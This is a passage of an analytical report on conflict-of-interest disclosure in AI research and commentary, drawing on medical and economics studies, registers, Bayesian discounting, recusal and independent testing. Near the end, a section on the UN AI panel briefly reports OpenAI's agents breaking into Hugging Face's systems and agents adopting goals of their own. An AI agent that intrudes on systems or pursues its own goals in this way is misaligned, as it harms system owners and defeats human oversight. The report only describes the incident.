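Disclosure did much less harm when choosers had time to reconsider or when a third party made the disclosure. It also did less harm when choosers decided alone, but they were still about four times as likely to follow bad advice after a disclosure as without one. None of these results is evidence that disclosure protected anyone.

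Someone reading an AI company's announcement at home probably feels little of this pressure, since nobody is waiting for an answer. An official meeting a developer's staff, or a manager buying software from a consultant, is more likely to feel it. Either could ask to receive the declaration in writing beforehand, preferably from someone other than the developer's staff or the consultant, and put off the decision until after the meeting.

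Listeners can also penalize advisers for disclosing a conflict of interest. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found in six experiments that people were more inclined to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. If disclosure is voluntary, this penalty gives people with a conflict a reason to keep quiet about it.

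### How doctors and reviewers use disclosures

Readers of research have more time and training than people choosing between lotteries. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and got replies from 269. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed industry funding, government funding or no funder.

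The doctors preferred drugs tested in rigorous trials, so they noticed quality. But the odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry funded the trial as when the government did (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.37 to 0.71). They discounted rigorous industry trials about as much as weak ones.

The experiment shows that doctors reacted to the funder, but it can't show whether they reacted by the right amount. Critics of disclosure can reasonably object that this reaction penalises good work, but some discount may be justified even for rigorous trials, because Lundh and colleagues found a bias in industry-funded research that standard quality checks did not explain.

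Other doctors reacted little to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists in which disclosing industry funding did not change how credible they found a trial. A three-arm trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that stating either one had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

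In the largest of these tests, *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) worked with a leading journal of emergency medicine for almost four years. The trial covered 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers. For each manuscript, software sent the authors' conflict statements to some reviewers and withheld them from others, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same work.

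On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.74 with the statements and 2.70 without them. Where the authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a difference of 0.11 (interval −0.05 to 0.26). A declared conflict is therefore unlikely to have lowered ratings by more than about 0.05 points.

Afterwards, reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. Yet when the researchers asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers barely differed from their actual scores. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes the result to a lack of clear guidance on how conflicts should affect a review. That seems likely, but the reviewers may also have been right not to change their scores, since a declared conflict doesn't show that a particular paper is slanted.

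A declaration is easier to use when the reader has something to compare the claim with. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. They did so only when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased and the two opinions arrived together. A newspaper could create similar conditions by printing a developer's score beside an independent one and saying who paid for each test.

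### Public registers of payments to doctors

A register requires the payer to report payments, so it doesn't rely on recipients to remember or admit what they received. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report many of their payments to doctors every year, and the government publishes them on a searchable website.

Earlier state laws give some evidence of how such rules affect behaviour. *Let the Sunshine In*, by Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, studied a 2009 Massachusetts disclosure law by comparing doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border, who had similar patients but were not subject to the law. Prescriptions in Massachusetts fell relative to its neighbours for all three classes of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with doctors monitoring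 their own behaviour.

*Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012), however, found that laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors switched from branded drugs to cheaper generic ones. Payment disclosure can evidently restrain doctors, but not reliably. A fall in prescriptions also doesn't show that patients received better treatment, since some may have needed the drugs.

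Registers have been more clearly useful as data. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked the national register to prescriptions for older patients. Doctors who had accepted even one meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often, and those who had accepted more meals prescribed it more often than those who had accepted fewer. The study can't show that the meals caused the difference, because companies may have bought them for doctors who already liked their drugs. But nobody could have looked for the pattern without records of who received how much.

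In a similar register for AI, developers would list the grants, fees, free computing power and travel payments they give to outside researchers and commentators. Large donors to AI safety groups and to campaigns against AI could report on the same form.

### What AI researchers have to declare

Conferences publish much of the most important AI research, and their disclosure rules differ. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, has told authors to declare both a paper's funding and related financial interests outside it. The 2025 instructions for ICML, its closest rival, said only that the final version of a paper can, and usually should, acknowledge people who helped and organisations that funded the work.

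The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, did not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked in early 2025. They proposed adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. They point out that the same researchers already have to declare their interests when they publish in academic journals. *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* all require it.

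Many AI papers appear first on arXiv, a public archive without peer review. As of 2025, its submission form had no field for funding or competing interests, so readers saw a declaration only if the paper included one. News coverage often begins then, months before any conference or journal applies its disclosure rules.

Disclosure rules may not be enforced. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress reported that only 16 of 159 conflict-of-interest policies for researchers at leading scholarly organisations (10%) covered enforcement of both disclosure and the management of conflicts. Many of the social media papers described earlier declared no competing interests despite their authors' company ties.

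Public claims outside scholarly publishing follow no common disclosure standard. A launch post clearly comes from the company selling the product, but it may quote customers or experts without stating what they received. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's safety tests, often name outside testers without giving the terms of their work. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 was unusually open in disclosing that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text.

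Podcasts identify sponsors' advertisements, but guests seldom disclose which shares they own. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let people forecast under usernames, so readers can easily track a forecaster's accuracy but will struggle to find out what that person invests in. Research institutes tend to disclose more, and both of the large forecasting surveys described earlier named their funder.

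### The philosophers' petition

In mid-2026, the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender circulated an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require conflict-of-interest statements. The letter had about 170 signatures when they wrote *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), in which they argue that philosophy never developed disclosure rules because it historically attracted so little private money. Technology companies now pay for a good deal of work on AI ethics through research centres, fellowships and consulting.

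Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) reprints the proposal. Authors would declare pay, grants and investments that could reasonably appear related to their research. They would also declare unpaid consulting, past jobs, special access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. The journal *Philosophy of Science* already requires every author to submit a declaration (*Publishing ethics*). According to a comment under O'Connor and Callender's article, *The Journal of Philosophy* would consider the letter before reopening submissions.

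The comments also show how hard it is to decide what counts as a disclosable interest. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, doubted that anyone could reconstruct who had paid for 20 years of conference travel. O'Connor replied that professors in California already have to disclose such gifts. Lin, who teaches there, thought most didn't. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested that authors keep a personal register of interests up to date and link to it from each paper. That would make repeated declarations much less work and let readers see how an author's ties had changed.

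Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosure but worried that journals might later refuse work connected to industry. Callender answered that the letter asks only for transparency, although he personally favours cutting ties in some special cases, such as tobacco and public health.

Victor Kumar, who replied at greater length in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (Open Questions), accepts disclosure but thinks it misses the larger bias. He thinks most work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, and that professional and social rewards push philosophers toward criticism more strongly than company money pushes them away from it. Callender replied that a small minority of industry-funded researchers had an outsized effect on the disputes over tobacco and climate change.

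Both points could be true, and neither man offers a count of the AI ethics literature. Kumar's objection is a good reason to make declarations cover money that rewards criticism, such as book advances and grants from campaigners, as well as company money. Professional approval is harder to declare, because almost every academic depends on it.

### Anonymous review

Many conferences and journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and a detailed declaration can reveal them. If a paper includes thanks to a particular developer for early access to an unreleased model, reviewers may be able to guess which laboratory produced the paper. NeurIPS therefore leaves the funding section out of the anonymous submission and prints it in the final paper.

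This delay probably does little harm. In the trial by John and colleagues, reviewers didn't know the authors' names either, and seeing the conflict statements had no clear effect on their ratings. But an editor may want the information sooner, for example to find a reviewer with no tie to the same company. Authors could give the editor the full declaration on submission, while reviewers see only a general description, such as "an author holds shares in a company whose product this paper tests". The journal would publish the full version with the paper.

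### A model disclosure and how to check it

Declarations often fail because they ask authors to judge whether they have a conflict of interest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes researchers who acknowledged company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. It argues that such researchers usually regard the money as irrelevant and aren't trying to hide it. A better form asks for facts and lets readers judge their importance.

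The example below is for Ruth Hallam, an invented professor who tells a newspaper in November 2026 that a new model can do most of a junior accountant's work. The model's developer, Northgate, is also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payer | Northgate, which makes the model |
| Kind of holding | Consulting fees; share options; a research grant to her university |
| Size band | Fees: 5% to 20% of her yearly income. Options: worth one to three years' income. Grant: $100,000 to $500,000, none of it for her salary |
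| Dates | Consulting since March 2025; options exercisable from June 2027; grant ended in August 2026 |
| Right of review | Northgate could read her test results before publication and remove trade secrets, but could not block publication. It did not review the interview |
| Access received | Use of the model for five weeks before release, and $40,000 of free computing power |

Reporting a stake in bands shows whether it is large for the person without publishing their exact income. Readers can tell from the right of review whether Northgate could have suppressed bad results. Early access belongs in the table because Hallam may hope to keep it.

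In an interview, Hallam could give a shorter version: "I consult for Northgate, I hold options worth more than a year's income, and it gave me early access." The newspaper could link to the full table. Hallam should keep dated copies of earlier versions so readers of an old claim can see which interests she had when she made it.

An auditor would first ask Northgate for its own list of payments to Hallam and compare it with her declaration. The university's grants office can confirm the grant, and the consulting contract should show the dates and the right of review. The auditor needs the options agreement itself, because public filings rarely list small holders. Northgate's account records can confirm the early access and the free computing power. A search of Hallam's earlier papers and talks might reveal other payers, whom Northgate would have no reason to mention.

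The auditor should choose people at random and include some who declared nothing, since the most serious omissions may be theirs. If the auditor checks 100 declarations and finds omissions in 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 20%. Random checks can also deter omissions. If the auditor checks one declaration in ten each year, someone who leaves out the same payment for five years has a 41% chance of being picked at least once (1 − 0.9⁵).

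People should have a chance to correct honest mistakes before the auditor publishes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that journals prompt authors several times during publication, keep a shared database of conflicts, and retract papers or remove reviewers when people fail to disclose. Retraction seems too harsh for a wrong date or size band, which a published correction could fix, but it may be appropriate when an author deliberately hid a large payment. Even a careful auditor will miss some stakes, such as an unwritten promise of a job.

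## Correcting for a stake: discounts, recusal and independent testing

Readers who know that a speaker has a stake in a claim still have to decide how much to believe it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the correction if the reader knows how often such speakers make the claim when it is true and how often they make it when it is false.

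### How far one claim should move a reader

The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if it is true / chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be able or unable to do a junior accountant's work, so the odds are 1 to 1. A speaker without a stake has an 80% chance of saying the model can do the work if it can, and a 20% chance of saying so if it can't. This speaker's claim multiplies the odds by 4, so the reader should now be 80% confident that the model can do the work. For a shareholder in the developer, the chances of making the same claim are 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false. The shareholder's claim multiplies the original odds by only 1.5, so the reader should be 60% confident.

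| Speaker | Makes the claim if true | Makes the claim if false | Reader's belief after the claim | Reader's belief after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Shareholder | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Four shareholders who had each judged the model independently would together bring the reader to about 84%, slightly further than one person without a stake would. Four colleagues who had watched the same demonstration would move the reader much less.

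These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, a researcher could list tasks that a developer's models proved able or unable to do, then check which ones the developer had claimed they could do. Suppose outside testers find 20 tasks that the models can't do, and the developer had claimed 12 of them. The estimated rate of false claims is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. Even if the 90% is exactly right, the reader's belief after a claim could reasonably range from 54% to 70%.

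Few developers have a record even that long. Outsiders have repeated very few of their tests, and company leaders have made only a handful of predictions whose deadlines have passed. Nobody can calculate such rates for warnings of extinction, so a reader who discounts those warnings is guessing at the rates. The reader can try several guesses and see whether any of them changes the decision.

### Statements against interest

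If the shareholder says that the model can't do the work, the reader's belief should fall to 20%, the same as after a denial from someone without a stake, because the shareholder would deny the ability only 10% of the time if the model had it and 40% of the time if it didn't, a ratio of 1 to 4. American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but they can admit one that was so damaging to the absent speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

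However, such a statement can only establish that the speaker believes it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was good evidence that he meant his warning, but people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

The calculation also assumes that the reader knows which claim would cost the speaker money. This is often unclear when a developer warns about its own technology. If the warning helps sales, the developer might issue it 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't, the same rates as for the shareholder's claim. If the warning invites expensive regulation, the rates might be 40% and 10%, as for the shareholder's denial. A reader who finds the two explanations equally likely can average the rates, which gives 65% and 35%, and should end up 65% confident in the danger. That confidence would be 60% if the reader were sure that the warning helps sales, and 80% if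 the reader were sure that it invites expensive regulation.

### How much readers discount in practice

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a conflict of interest reduces trust in research. They surveyed about 2,500 people, both academic economists and a representative sample of the American public. Each person read nine short descriptions of a study, rated how much they believed its finding, then learned of a conflict and said how much this changed their trust. The researchers varied the details at random, so comparing responses to different versions shows how each detail affected trust.

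Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of a payment mattered less than one might expect, since a $10,000 consulting fee cost the author 37% of readers' trust and a $1 million fee 44%. Control over the work mattered more. When a credit card company had supplied the data and could review the paper before publication, trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12%. (A later passage in the paper gives 17%.)

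Economists were also more lenient towards their own field. When they learned that a trading-strategy study was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists lowered their trust by 15% and specialists in industrial competition by 36%. For a paid expert witness in a supermarket merger, financial economists lowered their trust by 39% and the competition specialists by 23%. Specialists may know that such payments do little harm, but each group thought so only of its own field. If AI researchers are similarly lenient, they will be poor judges of how much to discount their colleagues' claims.

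The 28% understates the damage, because people who expect some papers to have conflicts will already have trusted the study a little less before they learned of one. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula in which *r* is the loss of trust and *λ* (lambda) is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict:

discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

They found possible conflicts in 39% of papers in a leading economics journal, so

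0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) ≈ 0.39.

A paper with a conflict is worth about 61% as much to readers as one without, a discount of 39%. This result depends on what share of papers readers expected to have conflicts, which the survey didn't ask. If they had expected none, the discount would be 28%, and if they had expected 70%, it would be 56%. The result also depends on how the researchers converted answers into numbers. They counted an answer that the conflict "somewhat" reduced trust as a 20% loss, although a language model they consulted suggested 50%. The comparisons between kinds of conflict are more reliable than the overall discount.

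### Whether the discount is the right size

People can sincerely apply too large a discount. To compare the discount they had measured with medical evidence, Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 studies of industry sponsorship. They found that the odds of a finding that suited the sponsor were 1.39 times as high with industry money as without it. If half of the unsponsored studies favoured the product, 58% of the sponsored ones would. The odds ratio varied widely by type of research. It was about 1.26 for randomised trials and 22.4 for observational studies, in which researchers have far more freedom over how to analyse the data.

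Applying the paper's formulas to these ratios gives a discount of about 10% for trials and 45% for observational studies, assuming a 50% starting belief, ordinary error rates and a gap caused entirely by bias. A uniform 39% discount would therefore be far too large for trials and slightly too small for observational studies. By analogy, a developer's score on a fixed benchmark probably deserves a smaller discount than its chief executive's remarks in an interview.

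A second check used the central bank research on quantitative easing described earlier. Barrios and colleagues assumed that central bank economists would report a significant effect 90% of the time if there was one and 52.5% of the time if there wasn't, which is close to the invented shareholder's 90% and 60%. Readers who knew these rates should trust a paper 16% less on learning that central bank economists wrote it. In the survey, the closest comparison was a former government expert witness, for whom trust fell by 14.5%.

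That match is less impressive than it looks, because under the assumed rates only about 71% of central bank papers would report a significant effect on output, and all of them did. With rates that fit the real papers better, the central bankers' findings would provide almost no evidence, and the justified loss of trust would be about 26%.

Readers seem to give too little credit to findings that hurt whoever made them possible. When a ride-sharing company had supplied the data, trust fell by 27% if the results favoured the industry and by 13% if they didn't. On the reasoning above, trust should not have fallen at all for the unfavourable results. Readers may also have distrusted both kinds of result because other researchers can't check private data.

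### When a discount goes too far

Barrios and colleagues propose a consistent discount for papers with conflicts of interest in literature reviews, court cases and academic promotions. A fixed percentage can give absurd results. In the accountant example, a claim from someone without a stake raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. Applying a 39% discount because the claim comes from a shareholder would reduce that 80% to 49%, below where the reader started, so the shareholder's praise would count as evidence against the model.

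Ignoring everyone with a stake also discards useful information. Suppose half of 100 claims are true and the shareholder comments on them all. A reader who ignores the shareholder and says 50% every time will have an average Brier score of 0.25. A reader who corrects for the stake will score 0.22, and one who hears from someone without a stake will score 0.16. The shareholder's comments therefore provide a third of the improvement that comments from someone without a stake would.

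The loss is greater when the claim is a warning. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its new model can break into the bank's software. The bank had thought this 5% likely, and precautions are worth their cost if the chance is above 10%. The same warning from someone without a stake would raise the bank's estimate to 17%, so the bank should act. From a developer that sells security products, the warning raises the estimate to only 7%. If the bank therefore does nothing, it will sometimes ignore a true warning because of who gave it. A cheap test by an outsider would usually be better than either believing the developer or dismissing the warning.

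### Combining studies when some are biased

Researchers who pool several studies face the same problem with more numbers. An ordinary meta-analysis gives each study a weight equal to one divided by its variance (the square of its standard error), so a company that can afford a very large trial will dominate the result. In a bias-adjusted meta-analysis, researchers first estimate how far each study is likely to be off and how uncertain that estimate is:

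adjusted result = reported result − expected bias

adjusted variance = reported variance + variance of the bias

Suppose an independent trial finds that a coding tool saves 10% of programmers' time, with a standard error of 3 points, and the seller's much larger trial finds 18%, with a standard error of 1. Ordinary pooling gives 17.2%. If analysts pooling the trials expect the seller's result to be about 5 points too high, with a standard deviation of 4, they treat it as 13% with a variance of 1 + 16 = 17, and the pooled estimate falls to about 11%.

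The seller couldn't regain its influence by recruiting more programmers, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the uncertainty about bias. The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the 5 and the 4. Medical researchers can take such figures from earlier comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, or ask several assessors who don't know the results. For AI, the figures would be mostly judgement, and people with their own stakes would argue over them. Publishing the pooled result for several values at least lets readers see how much it depends on the figures chosen.

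### Recusal and conflict-free majorities

Committees can try to keep members' financial stakes from influencing a decision instead of correcting for them afterwards. Under a recusal rule, members with a conflict of interest leave the room or give up their vote when the matter comes up. Other rules require that the chair, or a majority of members, have no conflicts.

Rules that limit conflicts of interest work only if they are enforced. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 medical organisations that had issued treatment guidelines in 2012. Sixty described their rules in a survey, and 41 of those said that most members of a guideline committee had to be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of the 41 had published a guideline in 2012 disclosing that most of its committee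 had financial ties to drug or device companies.

Some of the 25 may not have broken their own rules. The survey took place a year or more after the guidelines appeared, so an organisation could have adopted its rule in between, and some may count only ties to companies whose products the guideline covers. But about half of all the guidelines gave no information about members' ties, so there may have been further breaches. Only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for dealing with violations.

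For each additional safeguard in an organisation's policy, its guidelines contained 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products (interval 5% to 14%) and 32% more against them (9% to 60%). This is encouraging, but organisations that adopt many safeguards may have been cautious about new products anyway.

Recusal removes some of a committee's best-informed members, and the votes on American drug advisory committees suggest that it would change only close decisions. Members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely as the others to vote for approval, so if 60% of the others would approve a drug, about 68% of those with a conflict would. If a third of a committee's members had conflicts, removing them would lower the expected share in favour from about 63% to 60%. A committee can keep most of the expertise by letting these members answer questions in public, then leave before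 the others deliberate and vote. Of the 60 medical organisations, 36 barred members with conflicts from deliberating, drafting or voting on the recommendations concerned.

Recusal is harder to apply in AI than in medicine. A heart specialist paid by one drug company can sit out the discussion of that company's drug, but an employee of an AI developer has a financial interest in almost everything a committee on AI risk might say. That interest reverses when the subject is a rival's accident.

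### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an example of these difficulties. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four members have their main job at a large American technology company. Oweke adds that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its leaders have to write them, including those on conflicts of interest. By contrast, member states set the rules for the UN's panels on climate and biodiversity.

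Critics objected to the lack of detail about funding and members' interests as soon as the panel issued its preliminary report in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of interest by individual members. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues said the gaps were not evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations, recusal rules and pooled funding, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

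The dispute intensified in September. On the 21st, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

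In the panel's defence, its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to its published answers to common questions. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. The brief was also critical of OpenAI. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

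The brief's harshness doesn't settle whether the panel's conflicts of interest affected it. The obvious effect of ties to OpenAI's funders would be a milder text, but a donor who also held shares in a rival, or who financed work on AI safety, might welcome a severe one. Published declarations would let outsiders work out which conclusions would have suited each member and compare those with what the members wrote.

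A panel with no conflicts of interest could still repeat a developer's bias if it accepted the developer's figures without adjustment. Tucker and colleagues noted that the July report warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but then based many of its capability claims on evidence from developers. The September brief used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research.

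### Who pays the testers

Independent testing replaces a speaker's claim with a measurement, which is useful because developers' scores usually differ from outsiders' by a few points. But testers need money and access to models, and developers can supply both. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), the two companies were calling for outside safety checks in September 2026 while choosing the evaluators and developing their own audit systems.

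METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. It still depends on developers, because a developer can stop inviting a tester whose reports it dislikes. The developer may also control what the tester publishes, as when OpenAI required approval of METR's report on GPT-5. If readers of AI reports resemble the people whom Barrios and colleagues surveyed, a condition like that would reduce the report's credibility by about half, far more than most payments would.

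A tester that refuses developers' money needs other funding. Philanthropists can have stakes too, so relying on them exchanges one possible bias for another. Several donors with opposing interests would be safer than one. Governments can pay instead, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. Public funding doesn't depend on sales or donations, but a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also has a stake. Developers can also still withdraw access.

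Under pooled funding, those who pay for a test don't choose the tester. The best evidence for it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the central fund contributed by itself.

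AI developers could pay a levy into a fund for testing, and a public body could assign testers by lot. This would require enough skilled testers, and many people who know how to test the newest models have worked for the companies that make them. Barring them all would leave the testing to people who might miss a model's abilities or faults. A waiting period after leaving a developer and a ban on owning its shares would exclude fewer skilled testers.

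An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The experience in Gujarat suggests that how well these audits work will depend largely on who selects the auditors and whether anyone repeats their checks. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the safety tests it described, but not whether its chief executive's forecast of unemployment in 2030 is correct.

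### Joint studies and bets

When both sides of a dispute have a stake, they can design a study together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on the method and on which results would count for each side, so neither can easily reject the outcome. If Apple's researchers had designed their puzzles with someone who expected the models to succeed, that person might have caught the impossible river-crossing puzzles before publication.

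*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much after long discussion. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed less about the next thousand years, over which the worried group saw a 40% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI and the sceptics 30%.

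That is a modest result for a lot of work, and it suggests that the disagreement rests on assumptions that a few years of evidence won't settle. Joint studies are more promising for capability claims, which opponents can test within weeks.

Bets are a cheaper way to test whether people believe their own claims. Someone who says an event is 90% likely should be glad to risk $8 to win $2, and a refusal suggests they are less confident than they claim. People can even bet on extinction if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't done so by January 2030. At 2% real interest, $100 would grow to about $129 over those 13 years, so the terms favour Yudkowsky only if the chance of destruction is above roughly 35%.

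An ordinary bet is too small to matter to people with large stakes. An Anthropic co-founder whose fortune changes by about $240 million for each dollar the share price moves would hardly notice losing $10,000. The same sum could make academics, journalists and forecasters somewhat more careful. A bet rewards them only for being right, as the forecasting panel's accuracy prizes do.
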